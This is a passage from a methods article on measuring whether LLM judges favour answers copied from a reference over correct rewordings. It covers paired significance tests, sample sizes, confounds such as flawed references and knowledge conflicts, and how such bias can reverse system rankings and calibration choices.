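Repeats also provide a null test, in which there is no true effect to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one that compares two samples from the same model. Here, the tester can score the same copied answers in two runs and subtract one set of scores from the other. If the difference is clearly not zero, something is wrong with the procedure. A positive control checks whether the procedure can detect a real effect. Instructing the judge to accept only the reference's exact words should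 produce a large gap.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly self-consistent (0.992) but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges they tested. A judge could similarly reject the same good rewordings every time.

### The wording gap and its interval

In this invented example, a judge gives one verdict on each answer in 400 pairs, and each pair answers a different question. All the answers are correct.

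| | Rewording accepted | Rewording rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Copy accepted | 330 | 44 |
| Copy rejected | 14 | 12 |

The judge accepts 374 copies (93.5%) and 344 rewordings (86.0%). The 342 pairs with two identical verdicts cancel out, so the gap depends only on the other 58. With x for the pairs where only the copy passed, y for those where only the rewording passed, and n for all pairs,

gap = (x − y) ÷ n = (44 − 14) ÷ 400 = 0.075

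The standard error measures how much this figure would vary if the tester drew other questions of the same kind. Miller's formula for paired scores uses the variance of the differences within pairs, which are 1, −1 or 0 here:

standard error = √{[(x + y) ÷ n − gap²] ÷ n} = √{[0.145 − 0.0056] ÷ 400} = 0.0187

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 to 11.2 percentage points. Treating the copies and rewordings as two unrelated groups would give 3.3 to 11.7. The paired interval is narrower because some questions are harder to mark in either wording, and subtracting within pairs removes that shared difficulty.

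McNemar's test checks whether the 58 differing verdicts could plausibly be an even split. Without a preference, about 29 would favour each side. The statistic is

(x − y)² ÷ (x + y) = 30² ÷ 58 = 15.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 15.5 less than once in 10,000 tests. The free software package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applies a small correction that lowers the statistic to 14.5. When fewer than 25 verdicts differ, it calculates the exact probability instead.

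The test does not measure the size of the gap. If the same 58 differences came from 40,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 15.5, but the gap would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. A report should therefore lead with the gap and its interval.

When the judge gives graded marks, the tester subtracts the rewording's score from the copy's, averages the differences and applies a paired t-test. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* does this for changes in writing style, but its overall index averages the sizes of the penalties and ignores their direction. Random noise then counts as bias, so a wording test should keep the sign of each difference. The study also runs 18 tests at the 5% level, and about one would look significant by chance even if there were no bias. A tester with several judges or prompts can use Holm's correction, which Chandrahas's package includes.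 With ten tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### Separating the effect of matching

The crossed design gives four average scores. These are invented:

| | Answer in wording A | Answer in wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in wording A | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Reference in wording B | 0.94 | 0.97 |

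The copy leads by 0.08 when A is the reference (0.98 − 0.90) and by 0.03 when B is (0.97 − 0.94). The effect of matching is the average of the two leads, 0.055. Averaged over both references, answers in A score 0.96 and answers in B score 0.935, so wording A has a general advantage of 0.025.

A regression gives the same result and can include other influences, such as length. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, recommend regression for analysing graders and code each two-way choice as +1 or −1. Let X be +1 for an answer in wording A and −1 for B, and let Y be the same for the reference. Then X × Y is +1 whenever the two match:

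score = 0.9475 + 0.0125X − 0.0075Y + 0.0275XY

Each coefficient is half of a difference, so doubling the last gives a difference of 0.055 and doubling the first gives 0.025. The coefficient of Y shows that both answers scored slightly higher on average when B was the reference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the regression predicts log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), instead of the pass rate p. This stretches differences near 100% and reduces the distortion that a cap on marks causes.

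The advantage of A is interpretable only if A stands for the same kind of wording in every question, such as the benchmark's original phrasing. The matching effect doesn't depend on which wording the tester calls A. To calculate a confidence interval for the matching effect, the tester averages the two leads within each question and uses the standard error of these averages across questions.

### Several answers to one question

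If each question has several rewordings, the verdicts on them are not independent. A judge that fails to recognize a chemical's second name may reject every rewording that uses it. The interval above and McNemar's test both assume independent pairs, so they would overstate the precision.

A bootstrap that resamples whole questions corrects this. Whenever the program draws a question, it includes all of that question's answers. The middle 95% of the gaps from these resamples forms the interval. Chandrahas's package includes this method, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses it for paraphrased questions.

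If the 400 pairs came from only 100 questions with four rewordings each, and the differences within a question had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large. The interval would widen to about 2.5 to 12.5 points. The effect can be greater. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score.

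If the tester runs the judge more than once on the same answer, they should average the scores into one, because counting each repeat as a new pair would make the interval too narrow.

### How many pairs a test needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. For one pass-or-fail verdict per answer, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

where δ is the true gap and d is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. In the invented results, d is 58 ÷ 400, or 14.5%. A steadier judge might have 8%.

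| True gap | Pairs needed if 8% differ | Pairs needed if 14.5% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,562 | 2,838 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,257 |
| 5 points | 244 | 448 |
| 7.5 points | 104 | 195 |

Detecting the small gap expected from a capable judge may therefore take over a thousand pairs. Luo and colleagues faced a similar problem with 270 questions. They measured accuracy drops of 3.0 and 4.1 points when distracting documents were on the question's topic, and reported a significant effect for the two combined. A pilot run of about 100 pairs gives a rough value for d. Chandrahas's quick formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, and would give about 250 pairs in the last case instead of 195.

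Repeating calls can also improve precision, but only by reducing the judge's noise. In one of Miller's examples, four repeats halve the variance, and no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of it. For a fixed number of calls, new questions always reduce the variance at least as much as repeats do. Repeats may still be the better choice if people have to write and check every new pair.

Showing that a judge has no meaningful preference takes even more pairs. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small test can miss a large gap. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range of gaps too small to matter and checking whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. If that range is two points either way and verdicts differ in 14.5% of pairs, the check requires about 1,400 pairs even when the measured gap is zero.

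### Plotting score against overlap

A single gap compares only two wordings, but plotting the average score against lexical overlap shows where scores begin to fall. *Blind to the Human Touch* analyses judges' preferences in a similar way, but it measures the overlap between two competing summaries. The overlaps below come from the earlier example about sunlight, and the scores are invented.

| Version | Overlap with reference | Average score |
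|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reordered | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Synonyms | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Changed units | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Full rewording | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A straight line through these points drops by about 0.08 as overlap goes from 1 to 0. The line doesn't show the difference between synonyms and changed units, so the plot should also show the individual points.

Simple questions may have short answers that are easy to mark and share many words with the reference. This would produce a slope even if the judge ignored wording. Subtracting each question's average score and average overlap before fitting the line removes this effect.

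### The gap on wrong answers

The same calculation applies to wrong answers, with near-copies replacing copies and wrong answers in fresh words replacing rewordings. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 36 of 400 near-copies and 12 of 400 wrong answers in fresh words. The table shows these invented results beside the earlier ones.

| Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
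|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 93.5% | 9.0% | 84.5 points |
| Other words | 86.0% | 3.0% | 83.0 points |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 6.0 points | |

This judge separates right answers from wrong ones almost equally well in both wordings, but it accepts answers more readily when they use the reference's words. If it had accepted 3% of wrong answers in each wording, the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would be 90.5 points for copies and 83 for rewordings, and the judge would be worse at recognising correct answers in other words. The 7.5-point gap alone is compatible with either case.

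The acceptance rates have to appear beside the gaps so that readers can spot a judge that passes everything. Correct and wrong answers also need to be marked on the same scale, because the scale affected how often the judges that Yu and colleagues tested were too generous.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers often defend a judge by citing its rate of agreement with human markers. Norman and colleagues call this rate "exact match", where a match means that the judge and the person chose the same label, not that an answer matched the words of a reference.

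On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, their 21 judges had exact-match scores of 79% to 85%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance explains only part of the drop that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. If three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one-third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The exact-match score is also inflated because it leaves out every item that people called a tie, and these are the closest cases. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench votes without ties but on 66% with them, and 66% would give a kappa of about 0.49.

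Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. If a person and a judge each accept half the answers, they agree by chance 50% of the time. If each accepts 95%, they agree by chance 90.5% of the time, and an observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. Chance also inflates raw agreement between judges. Lelièvre and colleagues used three judges whose pairwise agreement on English short answers was 92.8% to 96.4%, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.90.

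Even a high kappa can hide a wording gap. In the invented results with 400 correct and 400 wrong answers in each wording, the judge rejects more than twice as many correct rewordings as correct copies. But its accuracy is 92.3% on answers close to the reference and 91.5% on the others, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.83, so someone who saw only these figures would conclude that wording hardly affects its verdicts.

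## Ruling out other reasons for a low mark

A judge can mark down a correct reworded answer for reasons unrelated to its wording. For example, the reference may leave out a correct answer, or the judge may have learned a different answer in training. Carefully checked pairs of answers rule out some of these explanations, because both answers make the same claim, so any objection to the claim applies to both. In ordinary marking, answers aren't paired, so any of these reasons can look like exact-match preference.

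### References with gaps and mistakes

Suppose the question is "Name a planet with rings", the only reference is "Saturn" and a student writes "Uranus". The answer is correct, but a judge that goes strictly by the reference rejects it. Because "Uranus" shares no words with "Saturn", this error looks just like the rejection of a paraphrase.

Such errors can be the most common kind. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judging against references alone produced 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones on 624 answers, mostly where the references were incomplete. The paper also examines 26 answers that human annotators considered factually correct but the dataset's reference-based labels counted as wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

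Those 26 answers are cases where the references had already failed, so they don't show how common the problem is. From a later sample of 400 answers, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks correct are factually wrong.

References can also be out of date or wrong. The same researchers audited the reference lists for 52 questions and found 11 partly wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They then gave judges references with deliberate mistakes. The judges' agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. A slightly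 wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one because it led judges to reject correct responses.

To find out whether the reference is at fault, people should first decide whether each rejected answer is factually correct, without seeing the reference, and then compare the answer with the reference. If a correct answer makes a different claim, the reference is incomplete or wrong. If it makes the same claim, the judge has failed to recognise a rewording. Both kinds occurred in the audit of 60 answers, of which 36 were equivalent to a reference and 20 were different.

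The tester can confirm the diagnosis by adding the missing answer to the list, worded differently from the student's answer, and running the judge again. For example, the tester could add "the seventh planet from the Sun" rather than "Uranus", because an exact match with the student's answer would probably pass whatever the original problem was.

Even a perfect reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a judge look for errors in summaries of news articles and varied what else the prompt contained.

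| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged as errors |
|---|---|
| Neither article nor reference | 80% |
| Article | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 70% |
| Reference summary | 85% |

Adding a correct reference summary to the article more than doubled the false alarms. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged sentences about facts that the reference summary omitted. However, a judge that flagged rewordings of the reference could produce the same figures. Sorting the correct sentences by whether the reference covers their content would help separate the two explanations. False alarms on covered sentences would point to rewording, because omitted facts would cause false alarms only on sentences the reference doesn't cover.

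On questions with a single correct answer, a judge given only the reference flagged just 4.4% of correct answers. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the correct answers in this test repeated the reference, which makes a low rate easy to achieve. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would treat correct answers that reword the reference.

### A conflict with what the judge knows

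A judge may also reject an answer because it contradicts what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this on 13 judges, using the false references mentioned earlier and an answer in sentence form generated to match each reference. Each false reference was either a plausible alternative to the true one or a random entity of the same type. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, Gianluigi Buffon became Jens Lehmann in one version and Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, in the other. The table shows how often six of the judges accepted an answer that agreed with the reference in the prompt, on one set of general-knowledge questions.

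| Judge | True reference | Plausible false reference | Random false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 98.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.9% | 96.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

The rejections seem to happen because the false reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge, rather than because the reference was replaced. When the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy was nearly the same as with the true reference. Accuracy fell further when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It fell less on questions about fast-changing facts, where the judge's knowledge is presumably weaker.

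Instructions helped only partly. With random false references, GPT-4o's accuracy over all combinations of answer and reference was 37.3 percentage points lower than with true ones. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced this loss to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason first increased it to 40.3. With plausible false references, reasoning first reduced the loss from 13.0 points to 8.1. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference. In one, the reference and the answer both gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o replied that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

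Even the two judges that almost always accepted matching answers sometimes failed to follow the random reference. When it contradicted a true answer, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B still accepted the answer 16.4% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 7.4% of the time.

These rejections rule out the claim that judges simply match copies, but judges could still have a smaller preference for them. A judge might reject copies that contradict its knowledge but still favour copies that don't. Each false answer appeared in only one wording, so the experiment can't show whether a reworded version would have scored even lower.

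In a wording test, such a conflict could widen the gap between the marks for copied and reworded answers on questions the judge would get wrong without a reference. The judge may accept a copied answer that differs from its own because it plainly matches the reference, but reject a reworded one because the match is less obvious. To check for this, the tester can ask the judge each question several times without a reference before the main run, then sort the questions by whether its answers agree with the reference. If the gap appears only where they disagree, the conflict is the likely cause.

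### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge with no reliable answer of its own depends on the reference. Krumdick and colleagues studied this with difficult questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked responses from six models, and five of those models also served as judges. The researchers separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows kappa between the experts and three of the judges on marks for single responses.

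| Judge | Own answer right, no reference | Own answer right, expert reference | Own answer wrong, no reference | Own answer wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrong. An expert's reference raised their agreement to about the level they reached on questions they had answered correctly, or above it. Some of the difference remained when the task was to choose the better of two responses. With an expert reference, Qwen reached 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.63 on the others.

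The responses came from models and the references from finance professionals or the researchers, so close matches in wording were probably rare, and the judges could evidently use a reference without them. However, many of the questions require a calculation, and a judge can check a final figure by comparing strings. References from GPT-4o that people had confirmed were correct worked nearly as well as human ones (0.61 against 0.69, with overlapping margins of error). Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than its style. Overall agreement could still hide a shift in favour of answers that sound like GPT-4o.

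A judge that can't answer the question may rely more on the reference's wording, though this experiment didn't test that. The repeated questions from the previous check can help here by separating cases where the judge has learned an answer that conflicts with the reference, and so gives the same wrong answer every time, from cases where its answers vary because it probably hasn't learned one. A much larger gap on the questions where its answers vary would suggest that the judge relies more on wording when it can't answer.

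Recognising a paraphrase doesn't require knowing the answer. Someone who has no idea how long sunlight takes to reach Earth can still work out that 500 seconds is about 8.3 minutes. The tester can therefore ask the judge in a separate prompt whether the reference answer and the rewording mean the same thing. If the judge answers no, its low mark may come from a gap in its vocabulary or arithmetic. If it answers yes but still marks the rewording down, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

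### Stricter marking with a reference

Judges tend to be too generous without a reference, so if the same reworded answers get lower marks when one is added, the drop may reflect less generous marking rather than a penalty for departing from the reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single responses without a reference and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to human markers.

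A drop in marks may therefore be a justified correction. The comparison needs copied answers as well, so that the tester can subtract any change that affects both wordings. These average scores are invented:

| | Copied answer | Reworded answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Reference in the prompt | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

When the reference appears, the reworded answers lose 0.08 and the copied answers lose 0.02, so only the 0.06 difference depends on the wording. The small gap without a reference may arise because one phrase generally scores higher than the other, although generous marking can hide such an advantage by pushing both scores towards the maximum. The comparison should also include wrong answers. If their marks fall by much more than those of the reworded answers, the reference has made the judge better at distinguishing right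 answers from wrong ones, even if it has also introduced a wording gap.

Control answers can show how a judge uses its scale. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, submits three for every case: the case's own reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. If the case's own solution doesn't get full marks, a mark slightly below full for a good rewording may only mean that the judge is severe. A high mark for the other case's solution suggests that the judge rewards legal style regardless of content, and a high mark for the repeated facts suggests that it rewards words shared with the question.

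### A score attached to the reference

Some grading prompts label the reference with a mark, such as "Score 5". Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this label affects the judge's own marks. Their dataset had a full-mark reference for each question, and they used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write others worth 1 to 4 points. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give marks close to the reference's score when they were shown these weaker references. This tendency was much smaller with full-mark references, and agreement with human markers was generally highest.

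The weaker references had worse content as well as lower labels, so the results don't show which of the two lowered the marks. A tester can find out by keeping the reference's text the same and changing only its label.

In a wording test, the reference's score label may affect the copied answer's mark more than the reworded one's. If the label is 3 out of 5, a judge could reasonably give the copy 3 and the rewording 4, which would hide a preference for copying or even reverse the gap. If the label is 5, giving the copy the same score as the label would raise its mark and widen the gap. A tester whose normal prompt includes a label should therefore run the pairs again without it. If the gap disappears, the judge was probably reusing the reference's score for answers it recognised as copies.

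### Can the judge's explanation settle the cause?

A judge's explanation for a low mark may leave out what changed the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers with invented labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled "2025" and the second "1950", but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 percentage points. Labels about who wrote the answer also affected the choices, but no explanation in any condition mentioned a label.

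The prompt partly encouraged this by asking for the verdict first and then a brief explanation of why the chosen answer was better, which made a reply about content more likely. A judge that explained itself before deciding might reveal more. Still, the prompt stated the labels explicitly, so they were easy to mention, whereas a preference for familiar wording would be harder for the judge to identify. Explanations can also contain false details, like the feedback on the one-word answer "solution" in the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

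Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used matched controls to find out what judges rely on. Their judges checked answers that cited internet standards, including some that newer standards had replaced. The prompt contained the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. In some runs it also contained a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the record's entries, so for 24 citations it wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

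| Judge | Documents only | With incomplete record | With incomplete record and a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

These judges often relied on a supplied record rather than the documents in front of them, whereas many judges in *Judging Against the Reference* relied on their own knowledge rather than a supplied reference. How closely a judge follows the material in its prompt evidently depends on the task.

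The judges' comments gave little sign of this reliance on the record. With the incomplete record, 75 of the 77 missed citations passed without objection. The judge may have failed to detect the conflict, or detected it and followed the record. Shah and colleagues then gave the judges an extra code for reporting that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini's missing comments were therefore partly due to the lack of a suitable code.

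A correct explanation can be misleading too. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations and correctly explained each time that a newer document had replaced the old one. In a control, the question had an earlier date, when the old document was still current, and the model flagged 43 of the same 48 citations. The control showed that the model mostly was not comparing dates, although its explanations on the first set suggested that it was.

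Reasons are still useful for sorting errors. Claude objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current document, but it never claimed that a newer one had replaced it, so these objections were unrelated to the error under study. In a wording test, the judge could choose from a list of reasons such as "different claim", "missing detail" and "unclear whether the meaning is the same". If it reports a missing detail that human raters can see in the answer, its reason is wrong and the cause of the low mark is still unknown. The tester should collect reasons in a separate run, because adding reason codes can change the verdicts. With the extra code available, Claude caught 13 of the outdated citations instead of 9, though Shah and colleagues did not test whether this difference was more than chance.

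### Matching results to causes

The table applies to pairs in which raters have confirmed both answers, except for the row about incomplete references, which applies to ordinary marking. Several causes can affect the same judge, so its results may fit more than one row.

| Pattern of results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The copied answer scores higher whichever wording is the reference, even when the judge knows the answer and confirms that both wordings mean the same | Exact-match preference |
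| The same wording scores higher whichever one is the reference | General preference for that phrase |
| The judge marks down the rewording and, in a separate prompt, denies that the two answers mean the same | Failure to recognise the paraphrase |
| A correct answer fails, then passes once the tester adds the missing fact to the references in other words | Incomplete or outdated reference |
| The judge often rejects copies as well as rewordings, and without a reference it keeps giving the same different answer | Conflict with the judge's knowledge |
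| The gap is large only where the judge's own answers vary from one attempt to the next | Heavier reliance on wording when the judge doesn't know the answer |
| Adding a reference lowers the marks of copied and reworded answers equally | Generally stricter marking |
| The gap changes when the tester changes only the score attached to the reference | Anchoring on that score |
| Copied, reworded and wrong answers all pass | A judge too lenient for the test to show anything about wording |

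## How the preference changes scores, rankings and training

A judge that rejects correct rewordings lowers a system's score more when the system often answers in its own words. In an invented example, system A answers 80% of questions correctly and uses the reference's wording in 70% of its correct answers. System B answers 84% correctly but uses the reference's wording in only 20% of its correct answers. If the judge rejects 15% of correct rewordings and makes no other error, A scores 76.4% and B scores 73.9%, so the judge ranks A above B even though B answers more questions correctly.

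| Share of all answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the reference's wording | 56.0% | 16.8% |
| Correct, reworded | 24.0% | 67.2% |
| Correct, but rejected by the judge | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| Score from the judge | 76.4% | 73.9% |

B is four points better than A, but the judge puts A ahead by 2.5 points.

### When the order reverses

Let θ be a system's true accuracy, w the share of its correct answers that are reworded, and g the wording gap. If the judge accepts all copied answers and rejects all wrong ones,

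score = θ × (1 − g × w)

B is the better system, and the judge ranks A above it when

g × (θ_B × w_B − θ_A × w_A) > θ_B − θ_A

The share of answers that are both correct and reworded, θ × w, is 24% for A and 67.2% for B. The order therefore reverses once the gap exceeds 0.04 ÷ 0.432, or about 9.3 percentage points.

| Wording gap | Score of A | Score of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80.0% | 84.0% | 4.0 |
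| 5 points | 78.8% | 80.6% | 1.8 |
| 7.5 points | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.8 |
| 15 points | 76.4% | 73.9% | −2.5 |

A gap of five points doesn't change the ranking but hides more than half of B's lead. If both systems reworded answers equally often, the judge would shrink both scores by the same factor and the better system would stay ahead. The ranking is therefore most at risk when two systems are close in accuracy but differ in style, for example because one was fine-tuned on answers from the same benchmark.

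Real judges make other errors too. If a judge also rejects a share e of copied correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong answers, the formula becomes

score = θ × (1 − e − g × w) + (1 − θ) × f

The last term can also differ between systems. Suppose the judge accepts 9% of wrong near-copies and 3% of wrong answers in fresh words, the invented rates used earlier, and each system's wrong answers follow the reference's wording as often as its correct ones do. Then f is 7.2% for A and 4.2% for B. Their scores rise to 77.8% and 74.6%, and A's undeserved lead grows to 3.2 points.

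### Correcting the scores

If people have marked a sample of the same answers, a tester can estimate the true accuracies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong answers it rejects. A system's score p is then

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

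and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges. The tester estimates q₁ from the answers people marked correct and q₀ from those they marked wrong, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. In the first example q₀ is 1, and q₁ is 0.955 for A and 0.88 for B, so A's corrected score is 76.4% / 0.955 = 80% and B's is 73.9% / 0.88 = 84%.

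Measuring the judge's errors once and applying the result to every system reduces the expense of human marking, but it works only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wording gap violates that condition. Pooling the correct answers of A and B gives a sensitivity of about 0.917. The "corrected" accuracies are then 83.4% for A and 80.6% for B, so the wrong system still leads, by slightly more than before. Shared values of q₀ and q₁ can never undo a reversal, because the formula then always gives the system with the higher score the higher estimate.

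Fiedler found such a failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. In biology, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model as worse, with high apparent confidence. Youden's J, defined as q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one of the judges, Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. There is no evidence that wording caused this difference, but a large wording gap would have the same kind of effect. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each system before relying on a shared correction.

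Measuring the judge's sensitivity separately for each system requires many human marks. With 200 correct answers from each system in the first example, uncertainty about the two sensitivities alone puts a margin of about ±4.9 points on the corrected difference, which is larger than B's true lead. About 300 from each would reduce the margin to ±4 points, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

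A tester who knows that wording is the problem can instead group the answers by their overlap with the reference and correct each group separately. In the example, accepted rewordings make up 20.4% of A's answers and 57.1% of B's. Dividing both figures by 0.85, the share of correct rewordings that the judge accepts, gives the true 24% and 67.2%. Using one rate for both systems assumes that the judge accepts their correct rewordings equally often, which would be false if B used more obscure synonyms than A.

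### Rankings of real systems

Grading by word overlap can change a real ranking. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that give AI agents a long-term memory. The systems answered questions about long conversations, and the researchers scored the answers with token F1, a measure of word overlap, and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. They ran the judge with three prompts from the developers of MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem.

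| System | Token F1 | Judge, MAGMA prompt | Judge, Nemori prompt | Judge, SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| AMem | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

AMem's F1 is less than half of SimpleMem's, but the judge scores AMem much higher under every prompt. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a "paraphrase penalty" in F1, since AMem's answers rely less on verbatim overlap. The order of the top two systems depends on the judge's prompt, and MAGMA and Nemori each rank first under their own developers' prompt. Jiang and colleagues include some of MAGMA's developers.

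In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a higher token F1 than GPT-4.1-nano on one set of health questions (0.287 against 0.266), but the judge scored GPT-4.1-nano higher (0.733 against 0.565). According to Buskila, GPT-4.1-nano tends to restructure its answers, which moves them away from the reference's wording.

The judge's ranking does not simply follow word overlap in either study. A gap of a few points could still have affected close comparisons, such as the one between Nemori and MAGMA, but nobody can tell whether it did without human marks for these answers.

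### Choosing how confident a system should be

Rejecting correct answers for their wording can also distort decisions that depend on a model's confidence. A developer may ask a model how likely its answer is to be correct and withhold the answer if the number is too low. The developer can use the stated confidence directly or adjust it with a rule fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. Developers often choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared error of the confidence.

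*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used exact match to label answers from two models on three datasets, then picked the confidence rule with the best Brier score for each combination of model and dataset. Human annotators later marked 141 held-out answers. On those answers, the chosen rules looked 0.239 points better than the models' stated confidence under exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse under human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). If a system released only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than stated confidence would, and only 7.8 more wrong ones.

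The result was weaker when the researchers repeated the procedure on 255 new questions. The chosen rule looked 0.121 points better with exact-match labels but was 0.017 points worse with human labels. The interval for that loss, −0.031 to 0.060, included zero. It excluded zero only when the researchers counted the models' refusals to answer as failures.

An identity explains how the comparison can reverse. Suppose two rules give an answer confidences a and b, and the grader gives it the label s. The difference between their squared errors is

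(a − s)² − (b − s)² = a² − b² − 2s × (a − b)

Writing the same expression with the human label Y and subtracting it leaves the part that the grader's mistake adds:

shift = −2 × (a − b) × (s − Y)

In one case from the study, the adjusted confidence was 0.72 and the stated confidence was 1.00. The answer was correct, so the stated confidence scored better by 0.08. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which made the adjusted confidence score better by 0.48. This changed the difference between the two scores by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, where −0.28 is the adjusted confidence minus the stated confidence and −1 is the change in the label from correct (1) to wrong (0).

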